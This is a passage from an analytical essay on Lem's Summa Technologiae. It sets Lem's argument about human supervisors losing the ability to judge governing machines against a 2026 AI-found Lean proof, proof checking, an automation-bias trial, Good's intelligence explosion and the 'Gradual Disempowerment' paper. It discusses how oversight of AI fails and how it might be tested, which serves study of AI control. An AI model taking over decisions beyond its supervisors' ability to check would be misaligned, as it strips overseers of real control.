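Rival machines could check each other, but Lem says that if they contradict each other, their theories are useless to someone who can follow neither. He thinks Ashby's amplifier would most likely take the form of machines that manage things. Local Coordinators would run production, distribution and research. They would conflict over investment and energy, so higher Coordinators would have to settle matters for a country, a continent and finally the planet. People would supervise each Coordinator, but the problems would be so complex that the supervisors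 would need machines of their own to advise them.

These advisers may give different answers even when all of them work properly, because they find answers by successive approximation and come to weigh conflicting needs differently, much as several people playing chess against the same opponent will play different games. Lem calls such a machine "biased", though it has no feelings. The supervisor cannot judge either of two answers, so he tosses a coin, which turns the "supreme coordinator" into a random selector. He does no better with a single adviser, since he merely carries a tape from one machine to another. Lem's dilemma is that a Coordinator is not worth building if it can handle no more variables than a person, but no person can check it if it can handle more.

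If both machines plan much better than people do, tossing a coin to choose between their plans still gives the country a good plan. But the supervisor is no longer in control, and control is Lem's main subject.

Lem next imagines a decree that forbids any coordinating machine too complex for its human controller to assess. He calls this "pure fiction" because a growing economy will need more regulation than people can provide. A complex civilization resembles a living body, in which billions of processes must stay within narrow limits at every moment, and nobody can stop it to see what is wrong. Lem assumes that societies will not choose to stay simpler, although some might accept a poorer economy that they could still understand. The decree is also flawed because, by Lem's own account, the controller "only thinks" he is in control, so he would be unlikely to notice that his machine had become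 too complex to be legal.

Lem ends the chapter with a regulator that only advises, while people always keep the final decision. But whenever they overrule it, they find that its advice would have served them better, because it took more into account. After "several painful lessons", humanity follows the advice like a well-behaved child.

Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose an adviser picks the better of two options 99% of the time, a person does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in about 21 cases out of 100, and the adviser will be right in 96% of those. A sensible person would soon stop overruling it. But the lessons would be harder to learn than Lem suggests, because a government that rejects the machine's advice sees only the results of its own policy. People might therefore end up trusting the machine too much or too little.

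### The Riemann proof

Mathematics now has a test case for the claim about unreadable theories. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and was released without a paper. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), the written version would take up 60,000 pages. Reading it at twenty pages a day would take more than eight years.

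People knew within about a day that the proof was correct. A formal proof is one that somebody, in practice a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). One program checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 parallel threads, and another took just under 28 minutes on 80 (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

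Anyone who relies on the result still has to trust that the statement at the top is really the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program is sound. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers both. The statement was already in Lean's standard library, and experts had vetted it. Several programs written in different programming languages accepted the proof, and two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

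Lem's coin toss leaves out the option of checking proofs. If two machines disagree about a mathematical question, the supervisor can ask each for a proof and run a proof checker on it, without following either argument. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. For example, confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is quicker than finding those two factors. The checker is also a much simpler program than the system that found the proof, and people can inspect it, so the supervisor avoids an endless chain of machines watching machines.

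Disagreement between machines, or between a machine and a person, can be useful even without a formal proof. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, of a more general form of the hypothesis. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's proof within about eight hours, although an expert had been reading it for months. When a critic points to a particular step, people have something small enough to check themselves.

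The proof also shrank quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all his checks the next day and proves the same five theorems. A proof can thus get shorter without proving any less, although Lem expected every shortening to lose something. He may be right about theories of society, since a simpler one may predict less.

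A short proof is not necessarily readable. Sernau's team also made an edition for readers, which is about four times as long as the compact one. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from several AI systems. In late November it ran to 265 pages and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Much like the books that the sage brought the king in Lem's tale, it is shorter than the original, has parts missing, and is still very hard. Readers of such versions may also be following an argument that no computer has checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's results, on the equations of fluid motion, does not correspond to the written proof.

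So Lem was right that people would receive results they could not follow, at least at first. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Clay Mathematics Institute is withholding its million-dollar prize until mathematicians understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must by definition be intelligible to people. Their definition would change what mathematicians call a proof, but not whether anyone can safely rely on the theorem. The institute can also wait until mathematicians understand the result, whereas the people supervising a Coordinator would have to make a decision by the end of the week.

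### Choices without a proof checker

A defender of Lem could reply that nothing like Lean exists for checking economic and political choices. Nobody can define a good society in advance as precisely as number theorists stated the Riemann hypothesis, and the only full test of a policy is to try it on people.

People can, however, easily check part of a Coordinator's work. Suppose a factory has 90 tonnes of steel and 90 hours of labour. A plough takes two tonnes and one hour, a stove takes one tonne and two hours, and each is worth 3. The machine proposes making 30 ploughs and 30 stoves, worth 180 in total. To show that no plan can do better, it also sets a price of 1 per tonne and 1 per hour. At these prices, each plough or stove uses inputs worth 3, the same as its own value, and the whole supply is worth 180, so no plan can produce more than 180. With a million products, the plan would be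 far harder to find, but checking it would still take only multiplication and addition.

The check assumes that a stove is worth as much as a plough. Lem's machines disagree about exactly these relative values, which no calculation can settle. That is a reason to ask people rather than toss a coin. If one plan favours hospitals and the other railways, citizens can argue about hospitals and railways without understanding either machine. Lem would rightly answer that nobody can set the relative values for every conflict in advance, but people could still settle conflicts one at a time as the machines revealed them. This would not have helped with the tooth medicine, where nobody noticed a conflict.

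Where no check exists, supervisors have to rely on their own judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of how well doctors do this. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult a language model's advice if they wished. All had completed twenty hours of training in the use of AI, which included judging its output critically. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, while those with sound advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the adjusted gap averaged about 28 points on each of them.

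The trial shows that trained people miss errors within their own field, and Lem's supervisors would face problems far outside theirs. It was small and had no group working without AI, so it does not show that the doctors would have done better alone.

Planted errors could also make Lem's decree easier to enforce. An inspector could insert known mistakes into a Coordinator's advice and ban any machine whose supervisors kept missing them, rather than rely on the supervisors' claim to be in control. But the inspector would need to know the right answers, as the researchers did, and the decree matters most when nobody knows them.

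## How was the book received, and did it anticipate the intelligence explosion?

The first prominent reviewer of *Summa* was Leszek Kołakowski, a philosopher who had moved from orthodox Marxism to criticism of the Communist Party. He discussed the book in November 1964 in *Twórczość*, then the leading Polish literary journal. Majewski (2018) recounts in *Between an Animal and a Machine* that Kołakowski praised the book's intellectual qualities but complained that Lem had mixed information and fantasy so thoroughly that nobody could separate them. Kołakowski joked that Poles were still dreaming of a telephone that connected Warsaw with its suburb Pruszków, and of razor blades that shaved.

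Kołakowski also thought Lem exaggerated what cybernetics could do for culture. Kolwas (2010), in *Kołakowski i Lem*, gives the example of a chapter on art in which Lem argued that literature was in crisis because cybernetics could now describe human behaviour more exactly. Kołakowski answered that the crisis should then have begun with Hippocrates' medical writings. Lem cut the chapter after the first edition and later said he regretted it.

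Lem never forgot that Kołakowski had called him "a brilliant ideologist of scientist technocracy", meaning someone who believes that every real human problem has a technical solution. Lem replied in a discussion in the journal *Studia Filozoficzne* that he was such an ideologist only as much as a man in a dinghy on the open sea is an ideologist of oars and sails.

The reply is good, but it doesn't answer Kołakowski's best point. Lem saw little value in beliefs that no experience can correct. Yet somebody has to give a governing machine its goals, and people have reasons for not handing it full power. Kołakowski pointed out that these goals and reasons are also values that no experience can correct, so Lem was a philosopher in spite of himself. The steel mill example supports Kołakowski, because no measurement can show whether the mill should be allowed to ruin its competitors.

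Lem and Kołakowski quarrelled again in 1991, when Lem published the essay "Thirty Years Later". He argued that virtual reality had fulfilled his forecast of "phantomatics", the creation of artificial worlds that nobody can tell from the real one. His evidence included a company that forbade its staff to drive for half an hour after a simulated drive. Kołakowski replied that he had never denied progress in illusions, but that a convincing evening with the young Greta Garbo was not yet possible. By 1996 Lem had admitted to "triumphalism". He compared the headsets of the day to a steam-driven three-wheeler of 1769, and phantomatics to a new Mercedes.

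Lem's view of the book remained generally favourable. In a 1992 interview, quoted in Prisco's *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae portrays a grim and sober singularity*, he called it "remarkably successful" because so much of it had come true. In "Thirty Years Later" he attributed this to his conviction that engineers would find a gold mine in the processes of life. That explanation hardly fits his main example, virtual reality, since a headset owes little to biology. He could also be much harsher, and once called *Summa* "a dreadful text full of showing off", as quoted in Konior's *Existential Technologies*.

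In the early 1990s, nobody could yet judge Lem's forecasts about machine minds. In 2018, Majewski thought the chapter on intellectronics had held up worst, because computers had developed in a completely different direction. Large language models became widely known soon afterward, and the chapter has held up better than his criticism of it.

### Editions and translations

Lem also complained that the book "sank without a trace". That was an exaggeration in Poland, where *Summa* had a second printing within the year, a long review in a major journal and a discussion among philosophers. Revised editions followed in 1967 and 1974. Zylinska translated the 1974 text, which she counts as the fourth edition, but Majewski and Okołowski (2003), in *Stanisław Lem*, call a 1984 edition the fourth. Zylinska also places the afterword "Twenty Years Later" in the fourth edition, but Lem wrote it in 1982,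 so it must belong to the 1984 edition.

The complaint was fairer abroad, at least in English. A Russian translation came out in 1968 and a German one in 1976, but until 2013 English readers had only fragments, which the literary scholar Peter Swirski and the German software developer Frank Prengel had translated independently. Zylinska repeats Lem's anecdote about a young woman who tried to translate the book and had to give up.

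### What English-language readers argued

Much of the praise in 2013 was for Lem's successful predictions. *Forgotten Masterwork*, a page on Lem's official site, reports that *New Scientist* marvelled at how much Lem "got right or even predicted", and lists artificial intelligence, search engines, bionics, virtual reality, nanotechnology and the technological singularity. The singularity is the supposed point at which machines surpass people and the future becomes impossible to foresee. The wording and most of the list closely match Zylinska's introduction, which doesn't mention the singularity, so the review is weak independent evidence that Lem foresaw these things.

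*The Art of Conjecturing*, a review in The New Inquiry, argues that there is a better reason to read Lem than his predictions. A prophecy loses much of its interest once it has come true, but the way a fiction writer thinks about technology in *Summa* remains interesting. Lem claimed to follow the scientist's method rather than the artist's, but the reviewer sees the artist's throughout the book.

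The journal *Science Fiction Studies* ran four essays on the translation. Hayles, in *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae*, finds the prose stilted, as if Lem were straining to impress scientists. She values the book for ideas that nobody has yet taken up seriously, and for what it reveals about *The Cyberiad*, the comic robot fables Lem published a year later. Some ideas that he dismisses in *Summa* as loose speculation became plots there. Wittenberg notices that Lem never decides how closely technology resembles biological evolution, and counts the indecision as a strength. It is less of a strength in a forecast, since Lem's case for farming information, for instance, depends on how far theories can grow as organisms do.

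Frelik makes a more damaging charge, that Lem ignores the social, economic and political setting of science. That is too strong for the chapter on intellectronics, where Lem wonders whose interests an advisory board would represent. But his regulator belongs to a whole country and his Coordinators to a whole planet, and he never asks who would own the regulator, pay for it, or profit from its mistakes.

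The Polish critic Jerzy Jarzębski objects to Lem's belief that reason can develop without limit. Zylinska reports that Jarzębski finds logical weaknesses in the idea of a reason that outgrows human intelligence and develops in unknown and possibly dangerous directions. For Jarzębski, Lem has put Reason in the place that God holds for Aquinas. Majewski disagrees because Lem avoided treating anything as an absolute, and he suspects that Lem chose the title mostly for its sound and ambition. Jarzębski's objection has some force against the later chapters, where engineers build whole worlds. But the argument about control requires only that machines be somewhat better than people at managing an economy, and Lem allowed that knowledge might reach a peak.

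The science writer Lee Billings read the English fragments of *Summa* in 2007 while covering the Singularity Summit, a conference on machines that might surpass people. In his Nautilus essay *The Book No One Read* (2014), he finds a central paradox in *Summa*, which is that humanity can keep control of its fate only by handing over its agency to far more powerful minds. He also thinks Lem was too optimistic and could scarcely accept that people might give in to complacency and decline. This is unfair to "The Big Game", in which Lem describes in detail how a civilization might abandon one science after another, but Lem did assume that people would never choose to stop.

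Konior draws almost the opposite lesson from the book. She uses it to argue against the belief that people can choose a good future and steer technology towards it. Lem says that a civilization contains everything its members wanted and also much that nobody intended, and Konior adds that our descendants may not share our morals. But being unable to foresee every result doesn't mean that people can't steer at all, and Lem's own advisory board does stop the plan to drug the drinking water.

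### Who had the idea first?

Readers who call Lem a precursor of current thinking about superintelligence may mean that he had the idea first, that his idea resembles the later one, or that later writers took it from him, and each claim needs different evidence.

Lem was not the first to expect machines to surpass people. Turing told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. Ashby published his design for an intelligence amplifier in 1956, and Lem credits him with the idea. In 1958 the mathematician Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation with his late colleague John von Neumann about technical progress so fast that history seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity". Ulam did not mention machine minds in that passage, and Lem expected the growth of science to slow down.

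The British mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in a 1959 lecture on perceptrons and other automata, five years before *Summa*. His better-known paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", came out in 1965.

Lem has a better claim to originality in his account of how people who keep the right to decide lose the ability to judge. But Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had come close to this idea in 1960, when he warned that people may act too slowly to stop a machine after giving it the wrong purpose. Lem mentions Wiener in this part of his argument.

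The date of that argument is also uncertain, because Lem revised the book. In "Doubts and Antinomies" he relies on Tikhomirov's 1966 chess study and recalls that lifts and subway trains stopped in Manhattan "a few years ago", most likely in the blackout of November 1965. He mentions the blackout between the decree against machines too complex to check and the final transfer of decisions, so he may have written some or all of these pages for a later edition. Only a comparison with the 1964 Polish text could settle this.

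The economic regulator is easier to date. According to Kolwas, Kołakowski's review already discusses the goals of a governing black box and people's reluctance to give it full power. Some version of the regulator example must therefore have been in print by November 1964.

### Good's argument and Lem's

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so if people built such a machine, it would be better at this than they are. It could then design a machine better than itself, which would be a better designer still. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

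The definition supports only the first of these improvements. An explosion also requires each machine to improve on the last by enough, and soon enough. Lem never used his figures for falling returns this way, but they show how much depends on the size and speed of each improvement. They imply that eight times the research effort only doubles the rate of discovery. Suppose research effort grows in proportion to the machines' ability, which starts at 1.

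If each discovery adds a fixed amount of ability, the rise from 8 to 64 needs eight times as many discoveries as the rise from 1 to 8. The machines now make discoveries twice as fast, so the second rise takes four times as long and progress slows. But if each discovery adds a fixed percentage, both rises need the same number of discoveries, and the second takes half as long. If the first eightfold rise took four years and each later one took half as long as the one before, all the later ones together would take another four years. Falling returns therefore don't rule out an explosion, though in practice the supply of chips and electricity would limit it.

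Lem's sections on the amplifier, the black box and the Coordinators contain no machine that designs a better machine. A machine with an IQ of 10,000 could presumably design a cleverer one, but he doesn't ask what would happen if it tried. People build more Coordinators because their economy has become more complicated; the existing Coordinators don't build their successors. Lem does say that these systems take over "in the course of their own evolution", but they grow by running a larger share of society. On the information farm, each generation of molecules builds on the one before, but this process produces a better theory without improving the farm itself.

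*Summa* does not anticipate the intelligence explosion in Good's sense. Prisco sees a resemblance to the singularity of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the term, because Lem expected machines to bring dangers "that we cannot even imagine today". The resemblance is slight, because Vinge thought the arrival of superhuman minds would make the future impossible to predict, while Lem was writing about machines that might develop personalities and immediately said he would try to outline some of the dangers. According to Palm, Lem probably never used the term "technological singularity".

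### The slow transfer of decisions

Lem's forecast is much closer to "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden leap in AI and without any machine that seeks power. These institutions have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, the institutions need people less and so have less reason to serve them. For example, a government funded by taxes on data centres instead of income tax could neglect its citizens because its revenue would no longer depend on their earning a living.

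Lem describes regulators that people first use to supervise a few complicated processes and that slowly take control of almost all of society. No one intends this, though people may imagine the regulators are greedy. He compares the result to the cave of Polyphemus, the giant Odysseus tricked by calling himself "No One". In Lem's version, no one is moving against us, and it is "for our own good".

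Lem differs from Kulveit and colleagues mainly in that his regulators go on serving people well. The harm he describes is largely psychological, like that of learning that some outside centre controls every cell in your body. You might find this unnatural even if you were healthier and lived longer. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's material interests to suffer too, because a system that doesn't need people may stop providing for them.

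The cause also differs. In Lem's story, people give up decisions because they can no longer follow them, whereas in the later paper they lose bargaining power, which could happen even if they understood every decision. For example, workers may know exactly why a firm replaced them with machines. The paper therefore explains why the institutions around a machine might stop serving human welfare, which Lem does not. Lem says more about the overseers, who may keep every legal power and still have no grounds for using it.

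### *Golem XIV* and the question of influence

Lem came nearer to Good in fiction. *Golem XIV*, published in full in 1981 and available in English in *Imaginary Magnitude*, consists mainly of lectures by a military supercomputer that can program itself and has lost interest in war. In the lecture "About Itself", Golem describes a ladder of higher and higher minds, each out of reach of those below. A mind can climb it by rebuilding itself, but may be destroyed in the attempt. Lem's sections on the amplifier and the Coordinators lack this kind of self-improvement. Good's explosion, however, has no gaps between levels to cross, and *Golem XIV* came more than twenty years after his lecture.

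Golem predicts that humanity will lose its leading place, either to machines or to people who have remade themselves. Palm objects that Golem has no good reason to rule out both happening. Csicsery-Ronay reads the book as the triumphant side of *Summa*, told by a machine that benefits from it, which is a reason not to take every line as Lem's own opinion. Billings, however, takes the prophecy that "in casting off man, man will save himself" as Lem's own view, and uses it as part of his evidence for Lem's optimism.

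*Summa* cannot have inspired Good's lecture, which came first. Most later writers in English would have found the book hard to get until it was translated in 2013, and Billings found that very few people at the 2007 summit knew the book or Lem. Later writers could still have met his ideas in the novels, or in the Russian or German *Summa*. Even after the English translation, Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie*, saw a gap between Lem's hopes for the book and its reception among Western philosophers of science and technology, and placed it in the legacy of *Solaris*.

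In *AI, czyli scenariusze końca świata* (2026), an article for the weekly *Polityka*, the journalist Wojciech Orliński writes that we can safely assume AI researchers' warnings owe something to Lem. He points out that Lem described long ago how AI might kill us all, that Lem is popular in Silicon Valley, and that two leading AI researchers, Wojciech Zaremba and Jakub Pachocki, are Poles. But a researcher can enjoy Lem's novels and get his worries about AI from somewhere else. A citation, or a researcher's own account of what Lem taught him, would be better evidence.

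Shared sources can explain much of the likeness between Lem and Good. Both wrote about perceptrons and worked with ideas that circulated widely around 1960. Majewski reaches a similar conclusion about posthumanism, by which he means the belief that people can use technology to overcome their biological limits. He writes that its likeness to *Summa* is considerable but accidental.
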